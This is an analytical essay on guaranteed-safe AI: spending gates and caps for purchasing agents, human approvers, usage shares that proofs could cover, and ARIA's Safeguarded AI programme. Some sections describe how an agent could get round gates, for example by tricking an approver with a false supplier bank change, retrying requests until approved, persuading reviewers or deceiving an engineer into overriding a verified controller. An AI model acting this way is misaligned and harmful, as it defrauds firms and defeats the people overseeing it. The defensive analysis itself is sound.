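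The ledger works only if its estimates are accurate. When tools falsely labelled final transfers as refundable, exposure exceeded the limit in 77% of runs. The wholesaler's cap avoids this problem by counting every euro as lost, but in Mohammadi's tests this cruder method allowed much less useful business. The firm also has to apply one cap to all its agents together, because ten agents with €5,000 each could pay out €50,000 a day.

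A cap also needs something to count. The firm can add up payments, but a thousand slightly misleading e-mails have no obvious total.

### Routes without a gate

The bound of €150,000 covers only money that leaves through the gate. If the agent can read a company credit card number, it can spend money on any website that accepts the card. It can also create a debt by emailing a supplier to accept an offer of €80,000 worth of stock. The firm might argue that the agent had no authority to agree, but the dispute could be expensive.

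A firm can close off ways around a gate by cancelling its spare cards and telling suppliers that only signed orders count. This is harder to do for dangerous equipment across a whole society, because a single manufacturer that sells ungated synthesisers gives an attacker a way around all the others. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore call for global industry standards. Until such standards cover nearly all the relevant machines, a gate protects against misuse of the machine it controls, but doesn't stop someone who can buy an ungated one.

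### People who can open the gate

An agent that is barred from paying unapproved accounts can still e-mail the person who approves payees. It might say that a supplier has changed banks and will stop deliveries tomorrow unless the firm updates its records. The e-mail breaks no rule about payments, and if the person approves the new account, the payee condition no longer blocks the payment.

Tegmark and Omohundro anticipated this, warning that AI could persuade, bribe or blackmail the people who control dangerous systems. Omohundro concludes that people should write the rules in advance instead of approving actions one by one. But firms take on new suppliers, so somebody has to keep updating the approved list.

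The evidence on human reviewers is discouraging. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who were asked to approve each action separately still let through about 40% of those seven.

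In another group, each person first set standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. This group let through about 60% of the improper actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day, and they personally approved 133 of the 148 improper actions that went ahead.

If a reviewer wrongly approves 40% of improper requests and judges each one independently, an agent that can try three times will get at least one approved about 78% of the time. A real accountant might be more careful with real money than a volunteer in a simulation. But Yan's prompts described each action neutrally, whereas an agent could argue its case, and AI has out-argued skilled human persuaders in experiments.

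Reviewers also get tired. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents' behaviour with files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt gave them too little information. For example, a request to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, and found that time pressure and trust in the agent affected how closely they checked. They recommend letting users reject a whole approach and not just one action, which would help against an agent that keeps rewording its request.

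Requiring approval for only a few high-consequence actions should make reviewers more reliable. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which sending more requests to a reviewer who gets tired eventually makes the system less safe. The result doesn't come from observing people, but it fits the reports of users who stopped reading prompts.

The wholesaler can also make its approvers harder to fool. Whoever adds a payee can first phone the supplier on a number from an old contract, and a different person can approve orders, so the agent has to deceive both people. Even if it does, the daily cap means that an owner who checks the bank statement every week would lose at most €35,000 before discovering the fraud. The cap should therefore be the hardest thing to change. For instance, the bank could require two people to visit in person to change it.

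## How much general-purpose use can be covered

How much of general-purpose use a guarantee can cover depends on what one counts. A gate on payments, for example, covers a small share of what a purchasing agent does, but perhaps most of the money it could lose. Some critics hold that most general-purpose use can never be covered, and the proposal's main advocates concede more of this than one might expect.

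### Where advocates and critics disagree

Joe Collman's challenge is to find a specification that would allow an AI to change somebody's ideas radically but not to drive them insane. A rule against all influence would be easy to write, but it would also forbid teaching. Collman doubts that an adequate specification is much easier to find than a solution to ambitious value alignment, which means giving an AI goals that match human values in general. If designers compensate for a poor specification with caution, Collman expects a system that does nothing, or one that keeps the world on some least harmful path that nobody would choose.

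David Dalrymple accepts much of this for chatbots. He thinks that until somebody solves value alignment, very capable systems should affect people's minds only by achieving goals that people have agreed on in advance. That would rule out a general-purpose chatbot of that capability until then. But he also thinks enormous economic growth doesn't require such a chatbot. One of his examples is a robot that installs solar panels without hurting animals or permanently altering existing structures, and talks to people only from a highly structured script.

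Collman was not reassured, because a malicious system could still manipulate people indirectly, through the results it delivers.

In January 2025, Nora Ammann took a similar position on chatbots, writing that natural language is too open a domain for anyone to specify safety formally. She also thinks the approach fits poorly where the outcome depends on what individual people do, unless there are enough people for their differences to average out. She considers it well suited to managing electricity grids, supply chains and research projects.

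Both sides largely agree about chatbots but disagree about how much valuable use remains without them. A commenter on Ammann's essay asked what fraction of economically valuable work powerful AI could do if developers may use it only on tasks where they can prove a solution both sound and unique. The commenter broadly agreed with Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who has maintained a widely used software-testing tool. In a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds welcomed verified software but argued that it won't outperform machine learning at the things machine learning does best. On this view, there will always be some work that only an unverified model does well, and developers need another way to handle its risks. He has also complained that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when asked whether the approach is feasible, and about the dangers of general AI when asked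 why it matters.

Steve Omohundro argues for much wider coverage. In his view, a powerful AI could solve any problem people want solved while accepting only formal problem statements and returning only solutions with proofs. It would need no goals of its own and no freedom to act. He also thinks that a complex system without a proof of safety is probably unsafe, because a powerful AI will find any flaws in the system.

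The weak point is the need for a formal problem statement. People want help with problems like getting a customer to pay without losing the customer, but nobody knows how to state that problem formally. Omohundro's example of a gate on DNA synthesis is narrower than his general claim because it assumes that a safety board has already listed the permitted sequences.

Hatfield-Dodds adds that restricting an AI to answering questions is an unstable arrangement, because anyone can turn it into an agent with a simple loop that asks which action to take next, carries out the answer and asks again. This is a strong objection to rules that bind only the AI's own interface. It is weaker against a gate at the bank or the machine, which would check the agent's requests no matter how someone had built the agent.

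### What people use assistants for

Usage data give a rough idea of how much a guarantee could cover. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified a representative sample of conversations from the consumer product up to July 2025. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80% of them. More than 70% of all use was unrelated to work. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* gives the individual shares from the study.

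Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) is more useful here because it classifies conversations by what Claude produced rather than by topic. It covers Claude's chat product and Cowork, its agent for office tasks. The table sorts both sets of figures by what determines whether an output is safe.

| Product | Kind of use or output | Share | What settles safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2025 | Practical guidance | 29% | The reader |
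| ChatGPT, 2025 | Seeking information | 24% | The reader |
| ChatGPT, 2025 | Writing | 24% | The reader |
| ChatGPT, 2025 | Programming | 4.2% | The artifact or a computer system |
| Claude, 2026 | Conversational outputs, such as explanations | About a third | The reader |
| Claude, 2026 | Written deliverables, such as reports | About a third | The reader |
| Claude, 2026 | Code and technical work | About a sixth | The artifact or a computer system |

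The remainder is a mixture that includes the 7% of Claude conversations with no identifiable output. The table has no row for physical processes because the outputs that control a boiler or a power grid mostly come from other software. Recipes and workout schedules count as advice, since a person decides whether to follow them.

Outputs that a verifier could check make up roughly 4% of consumer ChatGPT use and 17% of Claude's chat and office use, counted by conversation. Allowing for some calculations and database lookups in the remainder, a fair estimate of the total share is between 5% and 20%.

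That estimate generously counts a conversation as covered if somebody could prove just one useful safety property of the output, such as that a script deletes nothing. But it doesn't count checkable parts of a text, such as the figures in a report. Documents and reports are the most common output of Claude's work conversations, at 20%, and many contain numbers that software could compare with a ledger.

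The measured share of coding also depends on how conversations are classified. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* put coding at 35% of Claude use in February 2026, about twice the share that produced code in the later report. The two methods differ in several ways, but part of the gap probably exists because many people ask about code and receive an explanation rather than code. A proof could cover the program they are working on, but not their understanding of it.

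OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that guidance, writing and information-seeking were still the most common uses of ChatGPT in the second quarter of 2026, while making and analysing images and other media had grown to 7.8% of messages. At work, people were more than twice as likely as elsewhere to have ChatGPT complete a task or create something. This does not necessarily mean that work outputs are easier to check, because the category includes writing and editing, and much of the output is still prose.

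All of these figures leave out a lot of technical work. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which runs to September 2026, excludes business accounts and the coding agent Codex, and OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) suggests that people are moving technical work from chat to Codex. The breakdown of Claude's outputs also excludes its coding agent, Claude Code. If coding agents handled as many sessions as Claude's chat and office products, and every coding-agent session produced code, the checkable share would rise from 17% to 58%. Both assumptions are invented, and the second is certainly too strong, since people also use Claude Code to write blog posts.

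### Counting by value

A conversation that produces a working app is presumably worth more than one that explains a word. Anthropic doesn't report prices, but it measures computing use in tokens, which people or their employers pay for directly or indirectly. Among work conversations, those that build apps use more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, and a typical explanation uses about a fifth as many.

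Suppose one conversation in six builds an app at three times the median cost, and the other five cost the median amount. The app then accounts for

$$\frac{3}{3+5}\approx 38\%$$

of the computing. If the other five are all short explanations, its share is $3/(3+5\times0.2)=75\%$. Much of the code people request is shorter than an app, so the true share is probably lower than either figure. Still, weighting by cost could easily double the 17%.

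Token use is a poor measure of a task's value, though. Anthropic matched each conversation to the occupation that usually does such work, and found that tasks from the best-paid third of occupations used about twice as many tokens as tasks from the worst-paid third. But there are large exceptions. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, yet conversations about pharmacists' tasks used about a twentieth as many tokens.

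High pay also doesn't make an output checkable. Marketing managers earn about twice as much as editors, and conversations about their tasks use 2.5 times as many tokens, but the success of marketing depends on its effect on an audience. Chatterji and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT creates economic value through decision support, especially in knowledge-intensive jobs. Good advice about whether to open a second shop may be worth more to a manager than a year of scripts. If so, weighting uses by value could lower the covered share.

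The outputs that use the most tokens are also among the hardest to specify. Anthropic rated how much Claude decided for itself in each conversation, on a scale from 1 to 5. Calculations and translations scored lowest, because the request largely determines the answer. Apps, websites, games and presentations scored highest, because Claude has to choose among many possibilities. Across types of output, this rating rose with token use (a correlation of 0.68 in chat and Cowork).

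Someone could prove that a tennis club's app never shows one member's bank details to another. To prove that the app allocates courts the way the club wants, someone would first have to state those wishes formally.

A reasonable guess is therefore that useful proofs could cover about a third of the value of Claude's chat and office products. Proofs of everything the user cares about would cover a much smaller share.

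### Counting by risk

Someone worried mainly about harm would weight each action by the loss it might cause. Suppose a firm's agent takes 10,000 actions in a month. Of these, 9,900 are searches, notes and letters with an expected loss of €1 each, and 100 are payments with an expected loss of €500 each. A perfect gate on payments covers 1% of the actions but

$$\frac{50{,}000}{50{,}000+9{,}900}\approx 83\%$$

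of the expected loss. This is the best case for guaranteed-safe AI, and it explains how an approach that covers few conversations can still be worth a lot.

The result depends on the letters being nearly harmless. If one letter commits the firm to a contract that loses it €100,000, the gate's share falls to 31%. Rare, severe harm from text is hard to estimate, and a single case can outweigh all the harm the firm has measured.

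Across a whole society, how much proof can cover depends on the risk. Theft, sabotage and attacks on power stations have to pass through computers and machines, where proof can help, while bad medical advice, fraud and political manipulation work mainly through what people read. In the pharmacists' tasks, for example, an answer about whether two drugs are safe together takes few tokens but can kill someone if it is wrong.

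Some of the worst scenarios combine deception with physical sabotage. For example, an AI trying to sabotage a power grid might deceive an engineer into overriding a controller that had been proved safe.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed Safeguarded AI, the largest practical test of these ideas so far, with £59 million. The programme's plans have changed twice in ways that are relevant to how much general-purpose use can be covered.

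Dalrymple, who ran the programme before Ammann, planned in his original programme thesis to demonstrate the gatekeeper in at least one narrow domain. For an application to be suitable, scientists had to understand the phenomenon and be able to measure it, and its behaviour couldn't depend too sensitively on its starting state. Existing methods had to handle it well enough to give a baseline, and automating it on a large scale had to be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year.

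The candidates included balancing electricity supply and demand, managing mobile networks and supply chains, optimising clinical trials, and controlling medical devices and aircraft. The thesis predicted that the gatekeeper would matter in every area of business where reliability matters, which it took to be everything except entertainment, media, advertising and sales. Those four areas all work by affecting an audience.

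The plan never required guaranteed systems to cover most uses of AI. According to the thesis, competing governments and companies might agree to keep very powerful AI behind gates until the world was safe enough to remove the gates, provided this took less than 15 years and guaranteed systems meanwhile delivered more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI.

The reasoning comes from a simple model. Let $\alpha_0$ be the fraction of unconstrained AI's value that guaranteed systems deliver during the waiting period, $T$ the length of that period in years, and $\gamma$ the value today of a pound received next year. The fraction of total value that a patient actor keeps is then

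$$\alpha=\alpha_0\,(1-\gamma^{T})+\gamma^{T}.$$

The thesis sets $\gamma=1/1.0533$, based on the American interest rate at the time. In its hopeful case, guaranteed systems deliver 16.9% of the value for ten years, which gives $\alpha\approx66\%$. Only about 7 of those 66 points come from the guaranteed systems, and the other 59 come from unconstrained AI after the ten years.

This is the closest thing to an official figure for how much of AI's value guaranteed systems might deliver, and it is small. The 5% and 16.9% were assumptions about what would make cooperation attractive, not measurements of what engineers could verify. But they show that the programme's founder expected most of AI's value to remain outside the guarantee for years and still thought the approach worthwhile.

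The first change came in November 2025, when Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* that the programme would no longer fund a dedicated team to train AI for the gatekeeper. He expected ordinary frontier models to acquire most of the necessary abilities anyway. The programme would instead extend its modelling and proof tools from the control of physical systems to software, hardware, groups of AI agents and some less formal knowledge. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect power grids and water systems whose controls now communicate over the internet.

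The programme then dropped its planned second round of funding for physical applications and concentrated on cybersecurity. The website of Ammann's programme explains why. The physical applications were meant to demonstrate a much less risky way of deploying AI than a general-purpose chat interface. This demonstration would have mattered most if developers had kept dangerous models off the open market, and by then it was clear that they would not. A business is unlikely to accept a gate's restrictions on a model that its competitors use without one.

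In her May 2026 thesis, Ammann plans to start with secure software and move on to hardware, energy, transport, telecommunications and medical devices as the tools improve. Some of these systems would only advise people. For example, a planning tool might recommend a delivery schedule and prove that the schedule meets certain requirements in a formal model of the supply chain. The manager would still have to decide whether the model fits that week's circumstances.

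For subjects such as epidemics and economic policy, where causes are uncertain, she proposes verifying a model's consistency instead of its correctness. This would catch a forecast that contradicts its own assumptions, but it wouldn't establish that acting on the forecast is safe.

The programme has therefore moved from outputs whose safety depends on physics towards outputs whose safety depends on the artifact itself or on a computer system. The stated reasons were speed and urgency, so the move is not evidence that guarantees for power grids are infeasible. But it will delay the evidence for them, and the programme is due to end in 2027. Neither thesis includes open conversation. The closest items in the current list are workflows for healthcare and triage, where the steps, forms and decisions can be far more regular than in a chat.

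### Cheaper proofs and many narrow applications

Whether the limit is permanent depends on what causes it. For some tasks, the only obstacle is the amount of work needed to produce models, specifications and proofs, and that amount is shrinking quickly. In 2026, AI wrote proofs for 123 existing libraries and for parts of Signal's encryption. Comparable work used to take experts years. An estimate of what guarantees could ever cover, based on how much work proofs took in 2024, would have been badly wrong about software.

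Ammann also argues that the workflow can be general even if each application is narrow. The same modelling language, proof checker and review methods could produce separate guaranteed systems for a warehouse, a ventilator and a railway.

Whether a guarantee is worth paying for depends on how often the task is repeated. If modelling and specifying a task costs £50,000, the guarantee costs 5p per use when the task is performed a million times, but £5,000 per use when it is performed ten times. If AI reduced the initial cost to £50, the guarantee would cost only £5 per use even for a task performed ten times, and many more tasks would be worth covering.

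Rare tasks seem to make up much of general-purpose use. The Decoder reports that the ten most common tasks on Claude's website made up only 19% of its traffic in February 2026, down from 24% three months earlier. Perfect guarantees for all ten would have covered less than a fifth of that traffic, and people keep finding new uses. To cover most of the rest, the workflow would have to produce a sound model and specification for an unfamiliar request within minutes. AI may well be able to write them that quickly, but someone still has to confirm that they match what the user meant, which is rarely worth the time for a one-off task.

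### Changing the work to fit the proof

People may also start asking for different things. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, AI agents at the company worked six hours interactively for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Many now spend time building tools to monitor the agents instead.

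An employer in that position has a good reason to ask for outputs that software can check. Suppose an agent writes a wholesaler a thirty-page stock report every week, and nobody has time to read it. The wholesaler could instead ask for a list of orders, with a proof that they fit the budget and the warehouse and that no product runs out if demand stays within stated limits. Unlike the report, which depended on its reader, the list is an artifact that software can check. A guarantee now covers work it didn't cover before, without any advance in proof or psychology.

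Anthropic is an extreme case, and a company that sells AI has unusual reasons to use it for everything. But the incentive should spread wherever agents produce more than people can read.

Such changes can lose useful information. The report might have mentioned that a supplier seemed to be in trouble, but the list has no place for that. Somebody also has to set the limits on demand and notice when they no longer make sense. Wilmers and colleagues found that hiring managers at Anthropic now put more emphasis on autonomy and judgement relative to technical expertise and implementation, as one would expect if agents take over the checkable work and people keep the rest.

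In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they see a related "growing chasm" between its performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. A likely reason is that automatic checks make good training signals. Dalrymple makes this point about proofs, arguing that a model in training can sometimes cheat its way past a set of tests, but that a proof checker is much harder to cheat because it requires the code to work in every case. ARIA plans to release its tools openly, partly so that AI companies can train on them.

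If this continues, AI will improve fastest in the same areas where guarantees are available. The amount of covered work should then grow quickly, though its share of spending might not. Suppose people spend £50 on verifiable tasks and £50 on open-ended ones, and the price of verifiable tasks then falls by 90%. If people buy the same amount of each, they spend only £5 on verifiable tasks, whose share of spending falls from 50% to about 9%. The share returns to 50% only if people buy ten times as much verifiable work. That seems quite possible for software, but not for tax returns, because hardly anyone needs that many more.

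### Whether the remaining limit is permanent

Making proofs easier to produce doesn't help when nobody has a sound model of the task or an agreed specification for it. In open conversation, this obstacle is more lasting than the difficulty of producing proofs, for three reasons. People can raise any subject, in words nobody anticipated. There is no agreement on what counts as harm across all those subjects. And the effect of a reply depends on its reader, and no available theory bounds readers' responses tightly enough to support a guarantee.

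Each problem has partial remedies. A regulator can define harm for a narrow purpose, such as exceeding the maximum dose on a medicine's label, and a form can limit the topics people raise. But a general definition of harm depends on values as well as knowledge, so a more capable AI can't simply discover it. People's values and habits also change, and people adapt to the assistants they use. A model of how people respond to advice in 2026 might be unsound by 2030, even if it was accurate at first.

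Nobody has shown that a model of readers can't be both sound and precise enough to be useful, and predictions about the limits of AI have often been wrong. Dalrymple thinks capable chatbots must wait until somebody solves value alignment, which might happen one day.

If researchers found a way to make a model reliably care about the people it talks to, a general chatbot could be safe without having a formal guarantee. Its safety would come from the model's values, so a gate would add little and a guarantee might be less necessary. A guarantee in the sense of the 2024 paper would still require someone to turn those values into a specification and build a sound model of the chatbot's effects on readers.

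The critics are right that guarantees can't cover most conversations as people use assistants now, and on the evidence so far, no foreseeable improvement in theorem proving will change that. It is harder to defend the claim that general-purpose use as a whole is permanently out of reach, because how people use AI is changing. If agents do most of the work and mainly produce programs, schedules and transactions, guarantees could cover most of what AI does, even if they never cover a conversation.

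Dalrymple's example of a solar-panel robot shows how this could happen and what it would leave out. The robot's customers lose very little if it sticks to a script, because they want the panels. Somebody who wants to talk through a divorce or a change of career can't get the same help from a script.
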